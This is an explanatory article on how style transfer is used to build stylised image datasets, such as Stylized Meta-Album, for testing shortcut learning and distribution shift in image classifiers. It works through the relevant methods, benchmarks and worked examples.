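# Style transfer in distribution-shift benchmarks, and what stylised images reveal about shortcut learning

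## What does a stylised dataset test, and why make one?

Style transfer methods redraw a photograph in the colours and textures of another picture while keeping the object in it recognisable. Computer vision researchers use them to build stylised datasets, in which the same objects appear in many styles and the researcher chooses how often each style appears with each object. They do this to find out what an image classifier (a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list) depends on when it labels an image correctly.

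*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduces twelve such datasets and gives a small example with three kinds of bird and three styles. In the training set, the wood duck appears 428 times in a style taken from pictures of autumn leaves, but only 43 times each in a thunderstorm style and in the style of rayonism, an early form of Russian abstract painting. Each of the other two birds has a different usual style, in the same ten-to-one proportion. The test images show every bird equally often in every style. A classifier that ignored the bird and always gave the answer that was most common for the style, such as "wood duck" for autumn leaves, would label 83 percent of the training images correctly. On the test images it would be right one time in three, no better than guessing.

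Content is the usual word for what the label names, here the kind of bird. Style is the appearance that style transfer imposes, mainly colours, textures and brushwork.

### Why a classifier would learn the style

Nearly all the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A convolutional network, such as the ResNet-50 used throughout this literature, slides small filters across the image so that it can detect the same local pattern anywhere in it. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. Researchers usually pretrain the network on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which holds more than a million labelled photographs, and then adjust it to their specific task.

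The ordinary way to adjust the weights is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the weights θ with the smallest average loss over the n training images:

θ_ERM = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty for a poor answer on image xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ. The formula weights every image equally and has no term for how the network reaches its answer. In the duck example, a rule based on autumn colours already removes most of the loss, and the few images that contradict it have little weight in the average.

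In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule of this kind a shortcut: it does well on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails when the test data differ systematically. In their toy example, the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network of three fully connected layers easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the positions varied freely. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the same layout can't distinguish between these rules.

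Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, although people rarely disagree about stars and moons. They also note that a convolutional network's architecture would have prevented it from using the location shortcut. The architecture does not similarly prevent it from relying on colour or texture. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

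The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. It learned little about pneumonia and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

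### Three ways for training and test images to differ

Mussard and colleagues describe the making of an image with a short formula:

X = f(Y, Z, ε)

X is the image, Y is the content class, and ε is random variation, such as the pose of a particular bird. Z is a nuisance factor, which changes the image without changing the correct label. Examples are the background, a hospital's equipment or, in a stylised dataset, the style. The function f is whatever process produces the image from Y, Z and ε.

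In this notation, a spurious correlation is a link between Z and Y that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a property of a trained classifier, which may or may not learn to use that correlation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the correlation can be perfect. No training image then contradicts the shortcut, so only assumptions built into the network, or knowledge from pretraining, can favour the intended rule.

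Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, put the idea in terms of probabilities. For a single nuisance factor, their assumption reads:

p(X, Y, Z) = p(Y, Z) · p(X | Y, Z)

The frequency with which each class occurs with each value of Z, p(Y, Z), changes between training and testing. The last term, which describes how a class and a nuisance value produce an image, stays fixed. A stylised dataset comes close to meeting this condition because one program makes both the training and the test images, whereas with scans from two hospitals we can only guess that it holds. Any difference between the training and test distributions is a distribution shift, and stylised images can produce it in several ways.

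In a **domain shift**, Z takes values at test time that never occurred in training, so p_train(Z = z) = 0 while p_test(Z = z) > 0 for those values. For example, a classifier might learn birds in a cloud style and then be tested on birds in the style of Chinese painting. Wiles and colleagues require at least two values of Z in the training data, because otherwise the classifier cannot learn that Z can vary while the label stays the same. The cloud example does not meet this requirement because it has only one training style.

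In a **group shift**, the styles stay the same, but their link with the classes changes. The wood duck is an example, since five in six of its training images have the autumn style, against one in three of its test images. Wiles and colleagues distinguish this from what they call low-data drift, in which some value of Z is rare in training regardless of class. A classifier can then fail because it was trained on too few images with that value, without having learned any false association.

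In a **cue-conflict** image, Y and Z point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues show a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. Elephant skin already goes with elephants in ordinary photographs, so a researcher can test a trained classifier on cue-conflict images without first training it on stylised ones. Styles such as clouds and rayonism are unrelated to species unless someone builds a training set that links them. The test records which of the two classes the classifier chooses.

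Real data often mix several shifts. Animal photographs from automatic cameras, for instance, come from new locations at test time and contain very uneven numbers of each species. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on single and combined shifts, using more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, it largely determined the overall difficulty. With only mixed data, an experimenter cannot easily tell which case applies.

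### When the average hides a failure

A group is the set of all images that share one content class and one nuisance value, so three birds in three styles make nine groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min_g Acc_g

The Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the need for stylised datasets. The task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and the nuisance factor is the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the sizes of the four training groups. The right-hand column of the table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform if it used only the background.

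| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Average, weighted by group size | 4,795 in total | 95% |

A classifier that uses no information about the bird can average 95 percent accuracy and still have a worst-group accuracy of zero. One that misclassified every waterbird on land but classified the other three groups perfectly would average almost 99 percent.

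Real networks can come close to the background rule. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and stopped early, it reached 93.8 percent on average and 6.7 percent in its worst group. With standard training to the end, the figures were 97.3 and 60.0 percent. By then the network classified every training image correctly, those in the rare groups included, so it had fitted the exceptions without generalising well from them. (Both averages weight the groups by their share of the training data, as the table does. The test set itself has a more even mix.)

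### What collected and pasted images offer

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, they put 95 percent of waterbirds on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. Because they controlled the process, they could also make validation and test sets in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They note that they could not do this for their other datasets.

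CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the nuisance factor is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM reached 94.8 percent accuracy on average and 41.1 percent in the worst group. This gap is larger than on Waterbirds and arguably more troubling, because the groups are made up of people. But researchers cannot obtain a few thousand more photographs of blond men taken under the same conditions as the rest.

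Both datasets are still in regular use, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on them. But Waterbirds leaves little room for improvement. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.6 percent for Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from networks pretrained on images and text together, and exceeds 90 percent even when every training bird stands on its matching background. Because bird type and background are perfectly correlated in that case, the information needed to avoid the shortcut must have come largely from outside the Waterbirds labels.

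It is also not entirely clear what a ranking on such datasets means. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of the same methods on several datasets. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++, another image benchmark. With two classes and two nuisance values, a researcher has few ways to investigate the disagreement and cannot, for example, increase the number of groups beyond four.

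Other datasets offer more classes and greater changes of appearance. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven classes, among them dogs, guitars and houses, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In the standard test, a network trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 20.2 percent on average when a network had to work across domains, about twice the fall on an earlier benchmark made only of photographs. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories, drawn from art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

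The appeal of these pictures is that people really drew, painted or photographed the objects. But this also means that the dog in the sketch is a different dog from the one in the photograph, often in a different pose and with less detail. A fall in accuracy between the two therefore reflects both the change in style and everything else that changed. Some Office-Home categories also have only 15 images in the art domain, so a researcher who wanted a minority group a tenth that size would have only one or two pictures.

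*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) goes furthest towards realism, with ten datasets whose shifts arise in actual use, such as tumour detection across hospitals and animal recognition across camera traps. On each dataset, models given standard training did substantially worse under the shift, and existing remedies did not close the gap. In one dataset, the task is to classify the use of land or buildings in satellite images. An example classifier scored 55.3 percent on images of the Americas and 32.8 percent on images of Africa. Because the same building can't be photographed on both continents, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the buildings, the landscape or the supply of training images.

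### Control at the price of realism

Style transfer removes that difficulty. Mussard and colleagues redraw each photograph in 20 styles, which turns 4,531 pictures of birds into 90,620 and 20 classes into 400 groups, one for each combination of class and style. The same duck appears in every style, in the same pose and against the same scene. The experimenter can then create a spurious correlation of a chosen strength by leaving some images out of the training set. Image generators can provide similar control. *Breaking Spurious Correlations* uses one to create four new backgrounds for each training image. This changes what surrounds the object, while style transfer changes the surface of the whole picture, including the object.

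The drawback is that classifiers in practical use don't have to recognise stylised images, such as a duck in the style of rayonism. Mussard and colleagues concede that natural variation would be preferable, but say its sources are "usually not controllable and/or unknown". They defend style as a stand-in with examples from practice. If all the towns in a set of aerial images were photographed in summer and all the countryside in winter, a classifier could tell them apart by the light. Similarly, the colour of tissue slides varies with the stain a laboratory uses.

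The comparison seems reasonable for stains but rather weaker for seasons, which also add snow and remove leaves. It does not extend to a camera trap that photographs animals from a new angle, because style transfer keeps the layout of the original photograph. The process f may also damage the content, for example by painting over the markings that distinguish two species, so a model's error on such an image is not evidence of a shortcut.

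Koh and colleagues consider artificial shifts useful for clean experiments but give reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from them. Networks that withstand blur and noise can still fail on photographs from another dataset, and one method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Jeon and colleagues are more hopeful, since they found that a method that helps against one shift tends to help against others. Neither group's findings establish how far robustness to painted styles would carry over to images from a new hospital.

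## How does style transfer keep the object and change its appearance?

Style transfer starts with a neural network already trained to recognise objects. The program computes the network's internal responses to a photograph and a style picture, then makes a new image whose responses combine some from each. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced this approach. Later methods differ mainly in which responses they take from the style picture and how they turn the result back into pixels.

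### The method of Gatys, Ecker and Bethge

Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each of its filters produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The numbers, called activations, show how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position in the image. Filters in the early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and spots of colour, while those in deeper layers cover larger regions and respond to more complex patterns.

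To see what each layer retains, they tried to rebuild a photograph from the activations of that layer alone. The early layers gave back almost the exact pixels. From the deeper layers they recovered the objects and their arrangement, but lost the fine detail. They therefore used the activations of a deep layer to represent content, and measured how far a new image departs from the photograph with this loss:

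L_content = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

Pᵢⱼ is the activation of filter i at position j for the photograph, and Fᵢⱼ is the corresponding activation for the new image. The formula compares the two images position by position, so moving the duck's head to the other side of the picture would produce a large loss.

Style needs a description that leaves out positions, since otherwise the layout of the painting would come along with its brushwork. The same three researchers had developed one a few months earlier in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). For every pair of channels in a layer, they multiply the activations at each position and add up the products. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix:

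Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Take a layer with two channels and three positions. Channel 1 has the activations (1, 0, 2) and channel 2 has (0, 1, 1). Then:

- G₁₁ = 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 = 5
- G₁₂ = G₂₁ = 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 = 2
- G₂₂ = 0·0 + 1·1 + 1·1 = 2

The Gram matrix is [5, 2; 2, 2]. Moving the last position to the front in both channels gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each sum has the same terms in a different order, so the matrix stays the same. But if we keep channel 1 in its original order, (1, 0, 2), and reorder only channel 2, to (1, 1, 0), G₁₂ falls from 2 to 1. The matrix therefore depends on which features occur together, not on where they occur. If channel 1 responded to blue and channel 2 to curved strokes, a high G₁₂ would mean that the painting has many blue curved strokes somewhere.

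The style representation keeps some spatial information. Each activation summarises a small region of the image, so the style includes the arrangement within that region, and the regions are larger in deeper layers. Some information about position also survives near the borders, because VGG-19 surrounds each image with zeros so that its filters can operate at the edge, and some of its channels are active only there. Gatys and colleagues noticed this when a yellow box near the bottom left of a source picture also appeared near the bottom left of the synthesised texture.

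For one layer with N channels and M positions, the style loss is:

E = Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² / (4N²M²)

A is the Gram matrix of the style picture and G that of the new image. Gatys and colleagues average this over five layers, one from each of the network's five blocks, so that style covers both small and larger patterns. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L_total = λ_c · L_content + λ_s · L_style

The program then makes the image as follows:

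1. It starts with an image of random noise.
2. It passes this image through VGG-19 and computes the total loss.
3. It works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the loss, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it.
4. It repeats the last two steps, often hundreds of times.

In ordinary training the images stay fixed while the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

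Usually no image can match both the photograph's content and the painting's style exactly. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled". A large λ_s produces a textured version of the painting in which the photograph hardly shows, while a large λ_c keeps the photograph clear but matches the style less well. The researcher has to choose how strongly to stylise the image, because the method does not determine the right value.

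### AdaIN

Because it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every image, the original method is slow. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the optimisation with a single calculation on the activations. For each channel, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) gives the photograph's activations the same mean and spread as those of the style picture:

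AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is a channel's activations for the photograph, and y is the same channel's activations for the style picture. The symbols μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions.

Suppose a channel has the activations 0, 0, 4, 4 for the photograph, with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread gives −1, −1, 1, 1. If the style picture has a mean of 10 and a spread of 1 in this channel, multiplying by that spread and adding that mean gives 9, 9, 11, 11. The last two positions are still the strongest, so the photograph's layout survives, but the channel's average activation now matches the style picture's. In Huang and Belongie's illustration, the channel detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and AdaIN gives the new image the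 same average.

In the complete system, an encoder (the first part of VGG-19) turns both pictures into activations, AdaIN combines them, and a second network, the decoder, turns the result back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. They passed its output back through VGG-19 and penalised differences from the AdaIN activations and from the mean and spread of the style picture's activations in four layers. The AdaIN step has no weights to learn, so the trained system can apply a style picture it has never processed before.

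A blending coefficient, α, controls the strength of the style. If f is the encoder, g the decoder, c the photograph and s the style picture, the stylised image is:

T(c, s, α) = g((1 − α) · f(c) + α · AdaIN(f(c), f(s)))

In the worked example, α = 0.5 gives activations of 4.5, 4.5, 7.5, 7.5, halfway between 0, 0, 4, 4 and 9, 9, 11, 11. At α = 1 the style has its full strength. At α = 0 the decoder reconstructs the photograph, though it may not do so perfectly. An experimenter could therefore use the α = 0 image as a control to separate the effect of the style from that of the decoder.

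AdaIN transfers much less information than a Gram matrix. The encoder's last layer has 512 channels, which give 512 means and 512 spreads, but its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. AdaIN omits the relations between channels. Since it shifts and rescales each channel separately, the correlation between any two channels stays as it was in the photograph. If blue and curved strokes rarely coincided there, AdaIN can make both stronger without making them coincide more often. Some of the photograph's own texture may therefore survive even at α = 1. Huang and Belongie acknowledge that they align only the most basic statistics, and suggest matching correlations as a possible improvement.

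Gram matrices also miss some differences between features. *Neural Style Transfer*, a 2017 review, notes that features with quite different means and variances can have the same Gram matrix. For example, a channel with activations 2, 2, 2, 2 and one with 0, 0, 0, 4 both have a sum of squares of 16, although the first is a uniform surface and the second a single bright spot. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) adds that reversing the sign of every feature leaves the matrix unchanged.

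Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, computed here with a second-order polynomial. If we treat the activations at each position as one draw from a distribution, style transfer makes the new image's distribution resemble the style picture's. AdaIN does the same with a cruder summary of the distribution.

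### Swapping patches

Chen and Schmidt (2016), in *Fast Patch-based Style Transfer of Arbitrary Style*, used a different method, which they call style swap. They cut the activations of both pictures into small overlapping patches, typically three positions by three. They then replace each patch of the photograph with the most similar patch of the style picture, averaging the patches where they overlap. A decoder turns the result into an image.

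The result depends heavily on the layer in which patches are swapped and on their size. When Chen and Schmidt swapped patches of raw pixels, they only recoloured the photograph. Swapping patches in deeper layers made the style picture's textures more pronounced. Larger patches also brought in more texture but preserved less of the photograph's structure.

Style swap has a weakness that the global methods don't have. Huang and Belongie show that the style barely transfers if most of the photograph's patches match the same few untypical patches of the painting. A researcher who labels the results with the painting's style would have a group of images that mostly lack it.

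The table gives the time per image in seconds. The 2017 figures come from Huang and Belongie and exclude the time taken to encode the style image. The last column comes from Mussard and colleagues, who compared the methods on a laptop GPU before they built Stylized Meta-Album.

| Method | 2017, 256 × 256 pixels | 2017, 512 × 512 pixels | Stylized Meta-Album |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gatys and colleagues | 14.17 | 46.75 | over 60 |
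| Style swap | 0.171 | 3.214 | 0.022 |
| AdaIN | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

Mussard and colleagues thought the method of Gatys and colleagues gave the best images but was too slow. Their twelve stylised datasets contain almost 2.9 million images. AdaIN, at 0.020 seconds per image, needs about 16 hours to produce that many, whereas a method that took a minute per image would need more than five years on one machine. They chose AdaIN over style swap, which was nearly as fast, because they found style swap's images poorer, with less attention to the foreground.

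Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used the slow method, optimisation, to make their 1,280 cue-conflict images. They used the fast one, AdaIN with α = 1, to make Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. They chose AdaIN partly for its speed. They also wanted to train networks on one kind of stylised image and test them on another, so that the results would not depend on a single method. This is a sensible precaution, although both methods rely on VGG-19 features and may share some of their faults.

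### Diffusion models

Most recent work on style transfer uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. StyleID, a common point of comparison, needs no additional training. *Scheduled Style Injection* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes how it works. StyleID first runs the diffusion process backwards on both the photograph and the style picture to find the noise from which the model would regenerate each, and stores the model's internal features along the way. It then uses AdaIN to give the photograph's noise the mean and spread of the style picture's noise. Finally, it removes the noise step by step while altering the model's self-attention layers.

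In a self-attention layer, every position in the image has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a position's query with the keys of all positions, then averages their values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match well. StyleID keeps the photograph's queries, which mostly carry the layout, and takes the keys and values, which carry texture, from the painting. Each part of the duck receives the appearance of the parts of the painting that match it best. This resembles style swap, except that it mixes many patches instead of choosing one.

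Replacing keys and values at every step would gradually destroy the photograph's structure, so StyleID mixes the original queries back in with a weight of 0.75. The early steps determine the layout and the later steps determine the texture, so Kulkarni lowered this weight during the process and got a better balance between style and content.

Unlike a Gram matrix, this kind of matching can depend on position. Xie and Kitahara (2026), in *StyleID++*, swapped the top and bottom halves of a style picture, which would barely change its Gram matrices, apart from effects at the borders and the new seam. With ordinary attention-based transfer, however, the coloured regions of the stylised image moved too. The cause was position information that the model uses when it generates a single image but that has no meaning across two unrelated pictures. When Xie and Kitahara removed this information from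 the matching, the swap made almost no difference to the result. In a stylised dataset, position-dependent matching could give every image in a sunset style an orange band at the same height, and a classifier could learn the band's position as well as its colour.

Diffusion methods vary in what they damage. Xie and Kitahara compared several of them with their own:

- StyleAligned, InstantStyle, InST and DiffuseIT produced strong styles but changed the content, including a squirrel's pose and the face in a portrait.
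- StyleID kept the layout but coarsened fine detail.
- StyleSSP kept the structure but often left the style incomplete, and sometimes carried over objects from the style picture.

These judgements come from researchers promoting a rival method, though 20 people who rated images from three of the methods also preferred the researchers' method to StyleID and StyleSSP. For a dataset of bird species, losing small markings could be as harmful as changing the pose.

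Content leakage is the unwanted transfer of objects from the style picture. *TRACE* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the fact that the style picture has objects and a layout as well as colours and textures. *CLeaR* (2026) describes a trade-off in which methods that suppress leaked content more strongly also tend to weaken the style. If a recognisable animal from the style picture appears beside the duck, the label "wood duck" no longer describes the whole image.

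Computing time is another obstacle. On a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, Xie and Kitahara measured 2.8 seconds per image for StyleID, 5.5 for one version of their method and 23.5 for StyleSSP, with the last two producing larger images. Even at 2.8 seconds per image, a collection the size of Stylized Meta-Album would take about three months on one such GPU. Diffusion may also introduce a confound. According to *CNS-Bench* (2025), images generated by Stable Diffusion differ enough from ImageNet to lower classifiers' accuracy significantly, even without further changes. Those images were newly generated rather than stylised from photographs, but a diffusion-based stylised dataset would need a check for the same effect.

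### What "style" means in practice

In datasets made with AdaIN or Gram matrices, style means a set of statistics of a network's activations, taken over all positions in the style picture. Two pictures with the same statistics therefore count as having the same style, even if they look different to a person.

These statistics include colour. Huang and Belongie can preserve the photograph's colours only by first recolouring the style picture to match the photograph. Without that step, a classifier that fails on a stylised image may have failed because of the colours, the texture or both. Mussard and colleagues count colour palette, texture and delineation (how a picture renders outlines) together as the nuisance factor Z.

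Style also includes small shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, but its elements can still have a shape. A single bottle is an object, but a picture filled with bottles is a texture, and its statistics include the curve of a bottle's neck. Style transfer therefore mainly preserves global shape, the overall outline and arrangement. Local shape, the contours of small parts, can come from either picture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) notes that cue-conflict tests use the same division between shape and texture, because the stylisation model determines what counts as each.

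An image's style can also carry information about the object's identity. In their work on textures, Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in an ImageNet photograph from its Gram matrix alone. With the deepest layer they tried, the correct answer was among the classifier's top five guesses for 87.7 percent of the images, against 88.6 percent for the full VGG-19. The Gram matrix therefore held nearly all the information the network needed, even though it doesn't record the image's global arrangement. The result was weaker for earlier layers, and style transfer normally stops short of the deepest one, so a typical style carries less of this information. Still, a style picture of elephant skin can clearly supply strong evidence for "elephant", and cue-conflict images depend on such evidence. In Stylized Meta-Album it would be a defect, so the style pictures have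 to be chosen to avoid it.

It is less certain how much this depends on training the network on ImageNet. Gatys and colleagues could not generate convincing textures from a VGG network with random weights, and concluded that the learned filters were crucial. A year later, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reported high-quality textures from a single layer of random filters, and *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reported successful style transfer with an untrained VGG. Much of the separation seems to come from summarising over positions, whatever the filters are. Training still matters for stylised datasets because it shapes VGG-19's filters and so determines which patterns enter the statistics.

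People may group patterns differently than a comparison of Gram matrices would. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used twelve ImageNet-trained networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures of textures, which human annotators had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "scaly". A program then formed 47 clusters from the distances between Gram matrices, and the researchers measured how much each picture's cluster revealed about its category. A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits of information. The best layers gave about 2.7 bits, or half.

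The test shows only that distances between Gram matrices don't follow the human categories closely. A trained classifier might extract more from the same matrices. De Paolis and colleagues found no link between a network's result on this test and its Brain-Score, a measure of how well it predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. But with only twelve networks, they could have detected only a fairly strong link.

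Two style pictures that look alike to a person may have quite different statistics, and the program may treat two visibly different ones as nearly the same. Most classifiers that researchers test on stylised images were trained on ImageNet, as VGG-19 was, so they may be sensitive to much the same patterns. A change of style that people hardly notice could therefore have a large effect on a classifier.

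## How is a stylised dataset built and checked?

AdaIN can combine any photograph with any style picture, so anyone building a stylised dataset has to choose which pairs to make, then check that the objects are still recognisable in the stylised images.

Geirhos and colleagues took the styles for Stylized-ImageNet from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on the data-science site Kaggle. They stylised each photograph only once, with a randomly chosen painting, so two pictures of lemurs usually have different styles.

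Mussard and colleagues made every combination instead, which gives 400 groups in each of their 12 datasets and 4,800 in all.

| | Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized Meta-Album |
|---|---|---|
| Content | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 12 datasets of 20 classes |
| Style pictures | 79,434 paintings | 800 pictures, 40 for each of 20 styles |
| Versions of each photograph | 1 | 20 |
| Images | about 1.3 million | 2,859,980, at 256 × 256 pixels |
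| Average images per style picture | about 16 | about 3,600 |

The paintings in Stylized-ImageNet are chosen at random, so their style gives no information about the class. This makes the dataset suitable for testing whether a network can recognise objects without their usual texture. However, the images have no style labels, so researchers cannot use them to compare groups. For example, they cannot compare the same lemur in two styles, or make one style common among lemurs and rare among other animals.

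Stylized Meta-Album (SMA) allows both, but with only 20 styles. All 12 datasets use the same 20, so the 4,800 groups are far from independent tests of how classifiers respond to style. The project's website also lists a Mini version with 40 randomly chosen images per group. If the curators chose those 40 separately for each group, most photographs in the larger datasets will be missing some of their 20 stylised versions, which prevents exact comparisons across all the styles.

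Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check whether they had removed the useful texture. BagNets are modified ResNet-50 networks that can recognise small patches of an image but cannot use the spatial relations between distant patches. The researchers trained and tested each network on the same dataset, either ImageNet or Stylized-ImageNet, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, BagNet accuracy was 70.0 percent on ImageNet but only 10.0 percent on Stylized-ImageNet. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9 to 79.0 percent.

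Small patches thus carry far less information about the class after stylisation. They still carry some, since five random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one only 0.5 percent of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy was 48.9 percent, probably in part because patches of that size can contain local shapes such as an eye or part of a wheel.

### Choosing the photographs

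Mussard and colleagues started from Meta-Album, a collection of image datasets for research on learning from few examples. Its published images measure 128 by 128 pixels, which is too small for good style transfer, so they reprocessed the original photographs at 256 by 256. Where a dataset had more than 20 classes, they kept the 20 with the most images. They left out images with watermarks and images that a viewer would recognise mainly by colour.

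Style transfer can remove colour that a label depends on. In a dataset of ripe and unripe tomatoes, for example, a thunderstorm style could turn both grey. The ripe tomatoes would still be labelled "ripe", but the images would no longer contain the evidence for that label, so a classifier's errors on them would not show that it had relied on a shortcut.

The same argument applies to texture, but the selection was less strict about it. One of the 12 datasets labels pictures by their texture, which style transfer changes. Two others come from Meta-Album's plant-disease domain. Brown and yellow patches can be symptoms of disease, so the autumn-leaves style could make a healthy leaf look diseased.

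*What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason not to dismiss these datasets. It found that stylised training images improved the robustness of networks that identify materials, although that task also depends on texture. But the networks were always trained on the original photographs as well, so the result does not show how recognisable the materials remained after stylisation.

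### From 50 search terms to 20 styles

Mussard and colleagues selected their styles in four steps:

1. They chose 50 keywords for kinds of art and natural scenes, and used Google Image Search to download 100 pictures for each.
2. They took 200 of these 5,000 pictures at random and applied each to 20 random photographs. If one or more of the 20 results was unrecognisable to a person, they labelled the style picture "bad". It was "good" only if all 20 were recognisable.
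3. They passed the 200 pictures through VGG-19 and averaged the activations of five layers. On these averages they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, to separate good pictures from bad.
4. They used it to filter the whole collection, kept the best 40 pictures for each keyword, and chose the 20 best styles by hand.

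Ten of the final styles are kinds of art, such as fauvism and American impressionism, and ten are scenes, such as swamp, aurora and hurricane. Each style consists of 40 pictures found with one search term. Some of the terms seem likely to overlap, because "cloud", "thunder" and "hurricane" presumably all returned many pictures of dark skies.

Step 2 tests each style picture on only 20 photographs, so one that ruins 5 percent of photographs would still have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing. Step 3 adds the errors of the support vector machine, whose accuracy Mussard and colleagues do not report. VGG-19 was still a sensible choice because AdaIN takes its style from similar averages in the same network. But the filter targets only style pictures that make objects hard to recognise, so it can miss those that suggest a particular class, as the autumn leaves might.

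### The fidelity score

Mussard and colleagues also measured how much information about the content survives. They call their measure fidelity:

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ (Stylised accuracyᵢ / Original accuracyᵢ)

Each of N = 100 trials used three style pictures and three content classes, drawn at random, to make stylised images. A classifier consisting of a linear layer on top of the EfficientNetV2 network was trained to distinguish the three classes in these images. Its test accuracy was then divided by that of another classifier trained and tested on the original photographs.

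Suppose accuracy in three trials is 95, 90 and 80 percent on the original images and 76, 81 and 80 percent on the stylised ones. The ratios of stylised to original accuracy are 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, so fidelity is 0.90. All 20 styles in SMA had a fidelity above 0.8.

A score of 0.8 is less demanding than it sounds, because guessing alone scores above zero. With three equally common classes, guessing gives 33 percent accuracy. If accuracy on the originals is 95 percent, a style that hid every object completely would still score about 0.35 (33/95). A score of 0.8 means 76 percent accuracy, which is 69 percent of the way from guessing to the original result.

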